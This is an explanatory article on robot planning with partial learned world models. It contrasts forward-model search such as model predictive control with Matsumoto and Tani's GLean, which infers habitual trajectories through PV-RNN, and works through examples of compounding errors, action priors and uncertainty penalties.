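# How robots plan with partial world models learned from their own experience, with and without forward models

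## Why a robot's model of the world is partial, and the terms needed

In robotics, planning means working out in advance a course of movement that ends in a desired result. To plan, a robot needs a model of the world, which is a way of predicting what will happen. Engineers used to write these models by hand from the laws of physics. In *Model Learning for Robot Control*, Nguyen-Tuong and Peters (2011) explain that many researchers now estimate them from recorded data because robots have become complex, they work in untidy places among people, and accurate hand-made equations are hard to come by. But the data are always a limited record of movements and sensations, and the model's predictions beyond that record are guesses.

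A robot can plan with such a model in two broad ways. It can search over possible actions, using a *forward model* to predict what each action would cause, or it can infer a whole movement that ends at the goal and resembles movements it has already made. In *Goal-Directed Planning for Habituated Agents by Active Inference*, Matsumoto and Tani (2020) proposed the inference method, which they called GLean, to address weaknesses they saw in the search method.

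### An arm, two blocks and 120 movements

One of their test tasks makes a good running example. A simulated arm with eight joints and a gripper, modelled on an arm made by Tokyo Robotics, starts above a workspace about 30 cm square. One 5 cm block lies in front of the gripper and another behind it, with flat discs to its left and right. The positions vary at random from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of about 3 cm. The arm must grasp one of the blocks and set it on one of the discs.

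Matsumoto and Tani trained their model on 120 recorded movements of 80 time steps each. To plan a new movement, the model receives 17 numbers describing the start: eight joint angles, plus three coordinates each for the gripper and the two blocks. The goal consists of nine numbers, the final coordinates of the gripper and blocks. It doesn't specify what the joints should do or what happens between the start and the end.

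This record covers only a small fraction of the postures the robot could take. It contains 120 × 80 = 9,600 steps. With just ten possible settings for each of its eight joints, the robot could take 10⁸, or 100 million, postures, so even if every recorded step showed a different one, the record would hold fewer than one in 10,000 of them. The real share is smaller, because every movement starts from the same home position and some recordings end with padding. Ten settings is also too coarse for picking up a 5 cm block, since a joint with a range of 180 degrees would move in jumps of 18 degrees.

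A planner also has to know what each action does in each posture. If each of the arm's eight joints can turn one notch either way or stay put, the arm has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible actions at every step. That makes about 650 billion combinations of posture and action, without counting the positions of any blocks, and roughly 10³⁰⁵ possible sequences of 80 actions. Matsumoto and Tani argue that a planner that infers motor commands through a forward model tends to produce erroneous solutions unless the model has learned the outcome of every possible motor combination, which is intractable with many joints.

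A learned model can often predict very well what will happen in postures the robot has not tried, because similar postures lead to similar results. It cannot reliably predict kinds of events that are missing from its training data. For example, recordings of only grasps and carries offer little guidance on what happens when the gripper knocks a block sideways.

The recorded movements also have a regularity that a planner can exploit. Each one consists of 80 × 8 = 640 joint angles, but the movements differ mainly in which block and disc are involved and where the two lie on the table. Matsumoto and Tani build on this regularity. If the robot keeps to *habitual trajectories*, meaning paths through sensations and body positions like those in the training record, a model needs far fewer quantities to describe what it does.

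### State, action, goal and plan

LaValle, in *Planning Algorithms*, a textbook on the subject, defines a *state* as one distinct situation of the world. An *action* is something the planner chooses that turns one state into another, according to a transition function

x′ = f(x, u),

where x is the current state, u the action and x′ the state that results. The *goal* is a set of states, any of which will do. A *plan*, in its simplest form, is a finite sequence of actions leading from the initial state into the goal set. Where the future is hard to predict, a plan may instead assign an action to each state the robot might end up in. LaValle warns designers to keep irrelevant facts out of the state: a robot travelling through France has no use for the condition of light bulbs in China.

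In the block task, the 17 starting numbers serve as the state. The goal set contains every state with the gripper and blocks at the required coordinates, whatever the joint angles. With eight joints, there are many such states and many more ways to reach them. Researchers who study human movement call this motor redundancy. *Embodied skillful performance* gives the example of reaching for a single target, which a person could do with a virtually infinite number of arm trajectories.

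A robot has access only to its sensor readings, not to the state itself. *Proprioception* is sensing the robot's own body, here its eight joint angles. *Exteroception* is sensing the world outside it. In the simulation, this input is the coordinates of the gripper and blocks, which the simulator supplies exactly; a robot in a kitchen would have to work them out from camera images. Neither input includes how firmly the gripper is holding the block, although carrying the block successfully depends on it.

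### Forward, inverse, trajectory and partial models

Several kinds of learned model can connect these quantities, and they differ in what goes in and what comes out.

| Model | Input | Output | In the block task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward model | Current state and a chosen action | Next state | Where will the block be if the elbow turns 5 degrees? |
| Inverse model | Current state and a desired next state | Action | What torques will bring the joints to these angles? |
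| Trajectory model | The model's own internal state | Next sensations and body position together | What comes next in a movement of this kind? |

A forward model predicts effects from causes. Nguyen-Tuong and Peters note that learning one is therefore usually a well-defined problem, and standard regression (fitting a function to examples) is enough. One exception is a pendulum balanced exactly upright, which will fall left or right, while a model that predicts the average outcome has it staying where it is. Predicting many steps ahead is harder, because the obvious method feeds each prediction, along with its error, back in as the next input. A plan for the block task needs 80 such steps.

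An inverse model infers causes from effects, and there may be several right answers or none. For example, a two-part arm can touch a point with its elbow bent 60 degrees to either side. A model fitted to examples of both positions tends to average them, which gives a straight arm that overshoots the point. This problem arises when finding joint angles for a given gripper position. It does not arise when finding the torques that will take the joints from one set of angles to another, a problem Nguyen-Tuong and Peters class as well-defined.

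A trajectory model exploits that difference by predicting the joint angles along with everything else, which leaves only the easy inverse problem. Matsumoto and Tani suggest that a PID controller can handle it. This standard device pushes each joint towards its predicted angle with a force that depends on the remaining error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

Any of these models can be *partial*, meaning accurate only for some situations, actions or aspects of the world. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that predict the outcome of only some state-action pairs from models that predict only some parts of the state. In its example, a "pick up the block" action works when the robot's hand is beside the block but misses when the hand is across the room. A partial model can leave out the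 second case. The model in the block task is partial in both respects, because it covers only movements like the 120 in the record and predicts coordinates and joint angles but not, say, friction.

A partial model can still be useful. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, start from the premise that no organism could model its whole environment, and argue that a model used for action can leave much out and even get some things wrong. Acting towards goals helps because it limits experience to the part of the world that matters for those goals. In their simulations of a bacterium navigating by chemical traces, agents that explored purely for information learned accurate and comprehensive models, but used their data less efficiently.

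### Latent variables, priors and KL divergence

The 17 numbers do not include which block the arm is heading for, which shows only in how the movement unfolds. A *latent variable* is an internal quantity of this kind, which the sensors do not measure and the model has to infer. The *prior* is the probability distribution over the latent variables before new evidence arrives. In a trajectory model, training shapes the prior, and this *learned prior* encodes what is habitual. The *posterior* is the distribution after the evidence arrives. The evidence is a new sensation in perception and the goal in planning. Computing the posterior exactly is usually intractable, so models such as PV-RNN, the recurrent network inside GLean, approximate it.

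*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a posterior q and a prior p over a few discrete options it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p),

which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Matsumoto and Tani's simpler test task provides a case small enough to work by hand. A point moves across a plane to a fork and then goes left or right, with equal frequency in the training data. Treat the turn as a single latent variable, with a prior of 0.5 for left and 0.5 for right. Now someone sets a goal on the left, and inference moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Complete certainty of going left would bring it to ln 2, about 0.69.

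Suppose instead that the goal lies straight ahead, where almost no recorded path went, and that the prior gives that course a probability of 0.001. A plan certain to go straight then has a divergence of ln 1000, about 6.9, which is ten times that of a plan certain to go left. A planner that keeps the divergence low will therefore stay close to the courses that were common in the recorded paths.

KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping q and p can change the result. In the 0.9 case, it gives 0.51 instead of 0.37. The latent variables in PV-RNN are continuous, with one bell curve for the prior and another for the posterior at each time step. For two curves with the same standard deviation, the divergence is half the squared gap between their centres, with the gap measured in standard deviations.

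### Predicting with and without the action as input

Planning without a forward model can still involve prediction. GLean predicts every joint angle and every block coordinate for all 80 steps, but it doesn't condition those predictions on a chosen action. Matsumoto and Tani explain that a forward model predicts sensation from the current latent state and the current motor command, while their framework predicts it from the latent state alone.

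A forward model accepts any action as input, including one the arm has never made, and predicts the result, with varying accuracy. A planner can therefore use it to compare actions. A trajectory model instead continues a movement in a way that fits its latent variables. It doesn't take a proposed action as input, so the planner must change its latent variables to get a different movement.

The gap is narrower than this makes it sound, for a reason that comes from probability theory. Write o for the future observations and a for the future actions. Given the past, their joint probability factors in two ways:

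p(o, a) = p(o) p(a | o) = p(a) p(o | a).

The left-hand factoring predicts the future first and then uses an inverse model to find actions that fit it. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) uses this factoring to describe one family of large robot models. The right-hand factoring starts with proposed actions and then uses a forward model to predict their consequences. A model that has learned observations and actions jointly therefore contains an implicit forward model. This forward model can be extracted only for actions resembling those in the record, where p(a) is well above zero, because for other actions there is nothing to condition on.

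The term "forward model" is also used in two senses. GLean draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both reduce the mismatch between predicted and actual sensation. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, contrast it with the conventional account of motor control, in which an inverse model issues a command and a forward model uses a copy of that command to predict the resulting sensation. On their account, the motor cortex sends predictions of what the body will feel instead of commands, and reflexes in the spinal cord contract the muscles until the predictions come true. They still use the phrase "forward or generative model", but for a model that predicts sensations from their hidden causes and does not take a command as input. *Embodied skillful performance* objects that replacing commands with predictions only appears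 to solve the hardest part of the inverse problem.

The term "world model" is not settled either. In *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose using it for systems that predict what will happen if the robot intervenes, and exclude inverse models. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) also excludes models that only generate plausible futures. By that standard, a trajectory model on its own hardly qualifies, however good its predictions.

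The same split appears in the large robot models of 2026. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes an "imagine-then-execute" design, in which a video model predicts future images from the current view and an instruction, with no action as input, and a separate inverse model then works out the movements. This design closely resembles GLean at a far larger scale, but errors in the imagined video can carry over into the actions. *OpenWAM* (2026) treats video prediction, inverse dynamics and forward dynamics as separate parts that engineers can combine in different orders.

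### Two questions for the evidence

The claim that planning needs a forward model can mean two things. It can mean that a planner must consult a forward model while it plans, as a search over actions does. It can also mean that any system able to reach many goals must contain equivalent knowledge somewhere, whether or not anyone built it in. A robot that planned well without calling a forward model would disprove the first claim but leave the second open. For large models, *Physical AI* (2026) reports that whether the system must predict the future at run time depends on the architecture, and that real-world evidence for skipping this prediction is still limited.

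It can also be hard to know when to trust a learned plan. Both methods judge a plan partly by the model's own prediction that it reaches the goal, and a partial model can predict success for a movement that would fail. Matsumoto and Tani describe how a search without a learned prior can string motor states together arbitrarily until the predicted end point matches the goal. A planner kept close to habitual paths is less likely to do this, but it may fail to reach a goal that lies away from them. More experience does not always help. Tschantz and colleagues describe a "bad bootstrap", in which an agent learns a poor model early, acts on it, and so collects only data that confirms it.

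## Planning by searching over actions with a forward model

A planner can use a forward model to predict the results of different actions before the robot moves. Researchers have built planners this way since the late 1980s. The hard part is keeping the planner from choosing actions whose results the model predicts incorrectly.

### From simulated arms to latent dynamics

Kawato, Maeda and colleagues wanted to explain how the brain turns a goal for the hand into commands for the muscles. Many movements can reach the same goal (motor redundancy), and the group had earlier proposed that people choose the one whose torques (turning forces at the joints) change least abruptly. *Trajectory Formation of Arm Movement by Cascade Neural Network Model* (1989; journal version 1990) describes a neural network that finds such movements in computer simulation.

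The network is a chain of identical units, one for each time step. Each unit takes the current joint angles, velocities and torques, and outputs how the angles and velocities will change during that step. In the learning phase, the same torques drive both the arm and the network, and the units are trained to reduce the gap between the real and predicted movements. In the planning phase, the units stay fixed and the torques change. The network predicts where the current torques would take the hand. The error at the goal is then passed back through the chain by *backpropagation*, the standard method for working out how much each input contributed to an error. The torques are adjusted to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats until they settle. A smoothness term, whose weight falls slowly to zero, favours gentle movements among those that reach the goal.

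Jordan and Rumelhart (1991), in *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning*, use a forward model to train a controller. Supervised learning needs the correct output for each input, but in motor control usually only the desired result is known, such as where the hand should end up, and not the command that would produce it. They therefore learn a forward model, pass the error in the result back through it to get a correction to the command, and train the controller with these corrections. The better-known 1992 version calls this supervision a "distal teacher". Once trained, the controller produces commands directly, whereas the network of Kawato and colleagues searches afresh for every goal.

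Jun Tani, who later helped to design GLean, applied the search to a physical robot in *Model-Based Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation from the Dynamical Systems Perspective* (1996). The wheeled robot used a laser range finder to steer itself towards open space. It had to choose only where a new opening appeared, with 0 meaning carry on and 1 meaning take the new branch, so a plan was a string of zeros and ones. Different places could look alike to the range finder, so Tani used a recurrent network, whose internal state carries a memory of the route so far. In *Goal-Directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Extended Active Inference*, which introduced T-GLean, Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues (2022) describe Tani's approach as an extension of Kawato's model to robots with limited sensors.

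The robot wandered at random to collect data. After 49 recorded decisions, the network could usually predict no more than three steps ahead. After 102 it was often right for several steps, but once a prediction failed, the later ones failed too. After 193 it predicted accurately except where noise interfered, and its mean squared error had fallen from 0.131 to 0.009. Tani then had the robot plan a route to a dead end. Of the four plans the search produced, two were close to optimal, one included an unnecessary loop, and one led to the wrong place because the sensor readings there resembled those at the goal. The two good plans had only slightly lower costs than the others. Tani's method assumed that the robot had learned its surroundings sufficiently, and the paper leaves insufficient learning as an open problem.

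Camera images made the learning harder, since a single image contains many thousands of numbers. *Latent dynamics* models address this by using a network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state. The forward model then predicts how that list will change. Wang and colleagues give PlaNet and Dreamer as the landmark systems. PlaNet searches over actions in the latent space while the robot acts, as Tani's robot searched over branches. Dreamer uses movements predicted by the forward model to train a *policy*, a function that maps observations directly to actions. This is closer to how Jordan and Rumelhart used the model.

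### Rolling out, scoring and replanning

Most current planners of this kind follow the same procedure:

1. Record what the robot does as triples of state x, action a and next state x′. Fit a function f so that f(x, a) comes as close as possible to x′ across the record.
2. From the current state x₀, propose a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, … and roll it out on the model: x̂₁ = f(x₀, a₁), then x̂₂ = f(x̂₁, a₂), and so on to the final prediction x̂_T.
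3. Score the sequence by the squared distance between x̂_T and the goal, plus any cost for effort or travel.
4. Change the actions to lower the score, repeating steps 2 and 3 until time runs out or the score stops improving.
5. Execute the first action, observe where it really led, and return to step 2 from there.

Engineers call this loop *model predictive control*.

Step 4 can use gradients or sampling. A gradient planner backpropagates the goal error to the actions, as Kawato's network did. It can get stuck at a plan that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. Tani ran into this problem and added a chaotic disturbance that occasionally moved the search away from such plans.

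Sampling planners don't use gradients. The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) might draw 300 random action sequences from a bell curve, roll out each one and keep the 30 with the lowest scores. It then fits a new bell curve to those 30 and draws again. *Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) shifts the previous plan forward by one step, samples variations around it and averages them, giving more weight to those with lower scores. Sampling works poorly when there are many numbers to choose. Random guesses rarely get all 640 joint angles of a block-task plan right together, so planners usually look only a few steps ahead.

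In *K-PWM*, Rajkumar, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to 15 recorded movements for each of four simulated robots, then used MPPI to guide the robots' hands or fingertips around a circle. Average tracking errors ranged from 0.8 mm for a robot hand to 6.1 mm for an arm. Planning took about 6 ms per step on three robots and 22 ms on the fourth, slightly longer than the 20 ms its controller had between commands.

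### Errors that compound over steps

In a rollout, errors carry over from one step to the next. Suppose a model of the block task is off by 1 mm at every step, and the arm's physics multiplies whatever error already exists by a factor L. In the worst case, where all the errors point the same way, the total after T steps is

1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1) mm.

For the 80 steps of the block task, L = 1 gives 80 mm, which is wider than the 50 mm block. L = 1.05 gives about 970 mm in a workspace 300 mm across, while L = 0.9 gives at most 10 mm, however long the plan. L depends on the movement. A joint controller that pulls the arm back towards its target keeps L below 1, but contact can push it far above 1, because a difference of a few millimetres determines whether the gripper closes on the block or knocks it away.

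Training only on single steps makes this worse, because the model never receives its own mistakes as input. In *Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) give their model 32 recorded steps, have it predict the next eight by feeding each prediction back in, and train it to reduce the error across all eight. They then used the model to train walking policies for a four-legged robot over more than a hundred predicted steps, and the policies ran on the physical robot. *Back on Track* (2026), which uses planning to correct a robot's existing policy, gradually lengthens the training rollouts from one step to 16, so that the model first learns to predict single steps accurately.

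This repair covers sequences of actions like those in the record. It gives the model no information about unrecorded actions, which a search may favor.

### Search that finds the model's mistakes

In a simple invented example, a robot moves an object along a table with a single push of strength a. For any push between 0 and 1, the object moves by exactly a. With harder pushes the finger slips, so the object still moves only 1. The robot has recorded only pushes between 0 and 1, so the model "movement = a" fits its data perfectly.

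If the goal is 2, the planner minimises (a − 2)², picks a push of 2 and predicts no error, but the object moves only 1. Testing the model on more pushes between 0 and 1 would not have revealed the fault, since it predicts all of those correctly. Searching a wider range of pushes does not help either. With pushes up to 1.5, the planner predicts that the object will stop 0.5 short, and with pushes up to 2 it predicts success, but the object stops 1 short in both cases.

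*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that a score based only on the predicted end state does not keep the chosen actions, or the states predicted along the way, within the training data. The planner can therefore prefer a sequence outside the data to one inside it only because the model's error makes the predicted outcome look better. Gradient search has the same weakness. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) compares the action sequences it finds to adversarial inputs, which are tuned to make a network fail.

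Even if a model has no systematic bias, a planner that searches with it will, on average, overestimate the plan it chooses, because it picks the candidate that looks best. Suppose many candidate plans are equally good, and the model's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of 10 candidates will look about 1.5 better than it is. The overestimate grows to 2.5 with 100 candidates and 3.2 with 1,000. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) warns that, when a planner chooses among imagined videos, more candidates can improve the plan but also make over-optimism more likely, especially for actions that are rare in the training data.

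A plan can fail because the model is bad or because the search never tried the right action. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) separates the two causes by taking the expert action sequence that produced each goal and scoring it with the planner's own cost. If the expert sequence scores better than the plan the robot chose, the search missed it. If it scores worse, the model or the cost is at fault. Some planners in the study failed because of the search. The scoring was at fault on Metaworld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and for two models trained on real robot data and tested in a simulated kitchen. The paper's explanation is that a model's errors are small near its training data and grow away from it. Once the errors are large, the cross-entropy method (CEM) selects the actions whose scores they inflate most, and a larger search makes the plans worse.

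*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar division by changing the planner while keeping the model, cost function and computing budget the same. If a different planner avoids a failure, the model did not make that failure unavoidable. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence against forward models in general, unless someone has also tried a better search.

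### Action priors

One defence is to propose only the kinds of action in the model's training data. The planner can do this by drawing its candidates from an *action prior*, a learned distribution over likely actions. In the pushing example, a prior that allows only the recorded range makes the planner choose a push of 1, and the model correctly predicts that the object will stop 1 short of the goal. If the planner may push twice, it finds two pushes of 1 and reaches the goal.

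An action prior also has to capture how actions follow one another. In the training data for Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, *Measuring the Planner* found that neighbouring actions correlate at 0.87. Ordinary CEM draws each action separately, so its candidates are jittery sequences unlike those in the data. The study's alternative planner is guided by the blocks of actions on which the model trained, and it adds no setting to tune.

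*Back on Track* uses a prior that centres candidate actions on the one the robot's existing policy would take and varies them along smooth directions that the collected actions support. The candidates have to differ enough from the policy's choice to include a correction, but implausible ones move the model away from its training data and produce errors that the search can exploit. According to the paper, the prior reduces this exploitation but does not eliminate it.

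*Skill-JEPA* (2026) helps to explain why some exploitation remains. It plans over "skills", learned codes that each stand for a short run of actions, and trains the codes so that the planner's starting distribution matches the data. It also proves that the model's error on the planner's first candidates is at most its error on the training skills plus a penalty that grows from zero with the mismatch between the two distributions. But this bound covers only one prediction step and the first round of candidates. Once CEM refits its bell curve around the best scorers, the candidates no longer come from the distribution that the proof assumes, and the search has the most opportunity to drift towards the model's mistakes in these later rounds.

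A prior also limits what the planner can find. In *pico-WAM* (2026), two models each chose a 12-step plan from the same pool of 256 candidates, and neither plan moved the block. The cause could be the ranking or the pool, since a planner confined to a pool can't find a push that isn't in it, however hard it searches. *Search or Scoring?* tests a less restrictive use of ready-made action sequences, either starting CEM from them or adding them to its final candidates. This should help where the model is accurate but the search is weak. Where the scoring is wrong, good candidates may still rank below bad ones.

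### Penalties for uncertainty

The other main defence leaves the planner free to consider any action but makes unfamiliar ones expensive. In the pushing example, the recorded pushes centre on 0.5, so the planner can add a penalty for moving away from there:

J(a) = (a − 2)² + 3(a − 0.5)².

The slope of J is 2(a − 2) + 6(a − 0.5) = 8a − 7, which is zero at a = 0.875. The planner now chooses a push of 0.875, which is within the range of its data, and correctly predicts that the object will stop 1.125 short.

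| Planner, with a goal of 2 | Push chosen | Predicted shortfall | Real shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Recorded pushes only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty with weight 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Penalty with weight 3 | 0.875 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

The penalised plan moves the object slightly less far than the unpenalised one, but its forecast is correct, so the robot can tell before moving that one push won't be enough. With a penalty weight of 1, the planner still goes outside its data and overestimates the result. With a weight of 3, it is too cautious for some goals. For example, it chooses 0.625 for a goal of 1, which a single push could reach exactly. For any goal beyond 2.5, getting closer to the goal outweighs the penalty, and the planner goes outside its data again.

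A quadratic penalty around one point is a crude measure of uncertainty. A better one would stay low throughout the recorded range and rise outside it. A common way to get this is to train several models on the same data and measure how far their predictions differ. PETS, a planner from 2018, uses such an *ensemble*. Disagreement is useful only if the models extrapolate differently, however. If every model in the pushing example were a straight line, all of them would predict a movement of 2 for a push of 2, and the planner would detect no uncertainty. If one model's curve flattened after 1, its prediction would differ from the others.

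Rajkumar and colleagues use a model that tracks a bell curve over its latent state and widens the curve as the rollout proceeds. They penalize plans that make the curve wide. The model adds the same amount of fresh noise at each step for every state and action, so the penalty reflects how the predicted dynamics spread existing uncertainty. It does not directly measure whether an action was missing from the 15 recordings. The tracking results don't isolate the penalty's effect, because the rival models ran under the same controller. They are good evidence that a model fitted to little data can guide a fast search, but weaker evidence that the penalty prevents the search from exploiting the model's errors.

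### Replanning and retraining

Executing only the first action of each plan limits how long an error can grow, because the next plan starts from a fresh observation. In the pushing example, this lets even the unrestrained planner recover. Its push of 2 moves the object by 1, so it then plans a push of 1, and the object reaches the target. The penalised planner, also replanning after every push, chooses pushes of 0.875, 0.66 and 0.49, which bring the object to 2.02.

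Replanning works here because a slip does no harm. It could not correct a hard push that tipped the object over. If the model always makes the same error in the same place, replanning repeats it. With an object wedged against a wall, for example, the planner would keep choosing the same push and predicting success. Replanning also takes time, which is why the 20 ms limit matters in *K-PWM*.

Retraining corrects the error in the model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap* runs the gradient planner, corrects the trajectories the model predicted for its plans, and trains the model further on the corrected trajectories. This makes the model accurate in the regions where the planner tends to go. For the pushing robot, one recorded push of 2 that produced a movement of 1 would have the same effect, if the model were flexible enough to fit it. *Plausible Videos* proposes a version that needs no new data.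 It gives more weight in training to recorded actions that resemble those the planner chooses, but caps the weights to keep training stable. This can work only where the existing data include some such actions.

These repairs partly answer Matsumoto and Tani's objection that a forward model would have to learn the outcome of every possible motor combination. A planner restrained by a prior needs accurate predictions only for the actions it is likely to consider. Its score also looks much like GLean's, which adds a goal error to a penalty for departing from habit. According to Matsumoto and colleagues, the main difference is that GLean infers a smaller set of latent variables, while a forward-model planner searches the larger space of actions.

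## Planning by inferring a habitual trajectory

GLean also trades the goal off against habit. Its planner adjusts the model's latent variables until the movement they generate ends at the goal. The planner outputs this movement rather than actions, so an ordinary controller then steers the joints along it.

### From recorded movements to motor commands

The method has three steps, which run like this in the block task:

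1. *Learn which trajectories are usual.* Matsumoto and Tani train a recurrent network to regenerate the 120 recorded movements from latent variables. The network also learns a prior, which predicts the next latent variables from the movement so far.
2. *Infer latent variables whose trajectory ends at the goal.* The planner keeps the trained network fixed and generates a complete 80-step movement. It compares the first step with the 17 starting numbers and the last step with the nine goal numbers. It backpropagates both errors to the latent variables, together with a penalty for departing from the prior, adjusts them and generates the movement again. It repeats this cycle 1,000 times on several candidate plans and keeps the one with the best score.
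3. *Turn predicted joint angles into motor commands.* The finished plan lists eight joint angles for every step. A PID controller takes each set of angles as its target and works out the torques.

The inference step resembles the arm-movement network of Kawato and colleagues, except that the goal error changes latent variables instead of torques, and the learned prior penalizes unusual values.

Matsumoto and Tani describe a 2009 model by Arie and colleagues as a forerunner of GLean. The earlier model inferred only the latent state at the start of the movement, which set the rest of the movement. GLean infers latent variables at all 80 steps, so planning can also determine a choice that comes up halfway, such as the turn at the fork.

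### Predictive coding and active inference

Predictive coding is a theory of perception in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, compares the predictions with the actual input, and uses the error to revise its internal states. Active inference adds movement as a second way to reduce the error.

GLean's planner uses predictive coding with a goal in place of a sensation. It treats the goal as an observation already received at the end of the movement, and looks for the internal states that would have produced it. The controller uses active inference, moving the arm so that the sensed joint angles match the predicted ones. Adams, Shipp and Friston give this role to spinal reflexes.

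Ahmadi and Tani introduced PV-RNN, the network inside GLean, in *A Novel Predictive-Coding-Inspired Variational RNN Model for Online Prediction and Recognition* (2018). They state that it is not a model of the brain and does not explain any neurological data. In neural theories of predictive coding, each layer makes its own prediction and passes its error only to the layer above, whereas PV-RNN sends the error at its output back through the whole network by ordinary backpropagation. GLean's successes and failures are therefore evidence about one way of planning, but only weak evidence about how people plan.

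### The parts of PV-RNN

PV-RNN has two kinds of internal variable. The *deterministic* variables d follow exactly from the network's previous state, and in practice they come to represent the average course of a movement. The *random* variables z are sampled from a normal distribution at each time step and capture how individual movements differ from that average. For the block task, Matsumoto and Tani used 60 deterministic variables and six random ones across three layers.

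Each layer updates at its own pace:

h_t = (1 − 1/τ) h_{t−1} + (1/τ) × input_t,  d_t = tanh(h_t).

The input is a weighted sum of the layer's own previous d, its current z and the d of the layer above. The time constant τ sets how much of the old state remains after each step. In the block task, τ is 2 in the bottom layer, 4 in the middle and 8 at the top. Ignoring what new input adds, about a quarter of the top layer's state would remain after ten steps, compared with 0.1% of the bottom layer's. The top layer can therefore hold lasting information, such as which block the arm is heading for, while the bottom layer handles the joint angles.

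At each step, the network uses the previous d to compute the mean μ_p and standard deviation σ_p of a Gaussian prior over z. The prior can therefore be narrow at some points in the movement and wide at others.

The posterior, which describes the z that fits a particular movement, has its own centre μ_q and spread σ_q. Most models of this family compute these with an *encoder*, a second network that takes the observations as input. PV-RNN instead keeps a set of *adaptation variables* A for each recorded movement, two numbers for every z at every time step, and sets μ_q = tanh(A_μ) and σ_q = exp(A_σ). Training adjusts both these numbers and the connection weights by backpropagation. In the original network, μ_q and σ_q also depended on the previous d, but Matsumoto and Tani removed this link to simplify inference.

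Ahmadi and Tani chose this design for two reasons. If a recurrent network reads the observations directly, it can copy them into its deterministic variables without using z. PV-RNN receives no observations as input, so anything specific to one movement has to pass through z. The adaptation variables also carry information from later in the movement, because an error at step 60 travels back through the network to the variables at step 10.

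Planning relies on this second property. A planner has a start and a goal but no observations in between for an encoder to use. It can instead set the adaptation variables to zero and use the error at step 80 to adjust them at every earlier step. This is slower than using an encoder, because PV-RNN needs hundreds of passes for every new plan and an encoder needs only one.

In the block task, the smaller latent space does little by itself to make the search easier. The plan has six random variables per step, compared with the arm's eight joints, but each variable has a centre and a spread. Over 80 steps, the planner therefore adjusts 960 numbers to produce 640 joint angles. Most of the help must come from the prior, which gives each of the 960 numbers a sensible default.

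### Free energy, the learning objective

Training should make the recorded movements probable under the model. Computing that probability exactly would mean averaging over every possible sequence of latent variables, which is intractable. For any choice of posterior q, however, there is a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q‖p).

The first term on the right measures how well latent variables drawn from q reproduce the movement, and the second how far q departs from the prior. *Free energy* is the right-hand side with its sign reversed, so making it small pushes the bound up. In a recent statement of the model, Oyama, Sawada and Tani (2026), in *Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing*, write it as

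F = Σ_t [ ‖x_t − x̂_t‖² + w Σ_l KL(q_t^l ‖ p_t^l) ],

where x_t is the recorded sensation, x̂_t the model's reconstruction, l the layer and w the *meta-prior*, the weight on departures from the prior. For one latent variable, the divergence between the two bell curves is

KL(q‖p) = ln(σ_p/σ_q) + [(μ_p − μ_q)² + σ_q²] / (2σ_p²) − 1/2.

When the posterior and prior have equal spreads, the divergence comes only from the gap between their centres. A narrower posterior also adds to the divergence, so one centred exactly on the prior but half as wide has a divergence of 0.32. The prior's spread matters even more, because moving the posterior's centre 0.1 away from the prior's adds 0.125 when the prior has a spread of 0.2, but 12.5 when the spread is 0.02. A well-trained prior can therefore leave the movement free where the recordings varied and constrain it tightly where they all agreed.

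Training lowers F by changing the connection weights, which all movements share, and the adaptation variables, which are specific to each movement. The KL term draws each posterior towards the prior. It also draws the prior towards the posteriors of the recorded movements, so the prior comes to encode habit.

The meta-prior w can be interpreted as a measure of how much noise the model assumes in its predictions. If the prediction errors are random noise with standard deviation s, multiplying the bound by −2s² gives the formula above with w = 2s², apart from a constant. A w of 0.01 corresponds to noise of about 0.07, or 7 per cent of a workspace one unit wide. A w of 0.00001 corresponds to about 0.2 per cent, so the model must fit nearly every small variation in the data.

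### What the meta-prior does during training

Ahmadi and Tani examined the effect of the weight w on a very small problem. A simple machine repeatedly produced a 1, then a 0, then a random digit that was 1 with a probability of 70 per cent. They trained seven copies of a small network, each with one random variable, on ten sequences of 24 digits, using values of w from 0.1 to 0.0001. They then gave each network only the adaptation variables for the first step of a training sequence and let it generate the rest.

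With w = 0.1, the network reproduced the whole sequence, including the digits that the machine had drawn at random. With 0.025 and 0.01, it got every fixed digit right, but its random digits first differed from the original at the 11th and 8th steps, respectively. With 0.0001, it got even the fixed digits wrong. Intermediate values of w best matched the real probabilities.

A high weight made the network memorise because its prior is learned. In a standard variational autoencoder, which has the same two-part objective, the prior is a fixed bell curve, and a higher weight reduces overfitting. In PV-RNN, a high weight forces the prior and the posteriors together, which is easiest if the prior predicts each training sequence exactly. The network does this with deterministic dynamics so sensitive to the starting state that its output looks random. A robot with habits formed this way can repeat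 its recorded movements but has little ability to vary them.

### Choosing between the habitual plan and the goal

Planning uses nearly the same formula. In the form that Matsumoto and colleagues gave in 2022, with the weight included, the planner minimises

G = goal error at the last step + w Σ_t KL(q_t‖p_t).

The equation in the 2020 paper differs in one sign. It adds the KL terms for all steps after the first to a quantity that the planner maximises, which would reward departures from habit. Everywhere else in that paper, departures are penalised, so the sign looks like a misprint.

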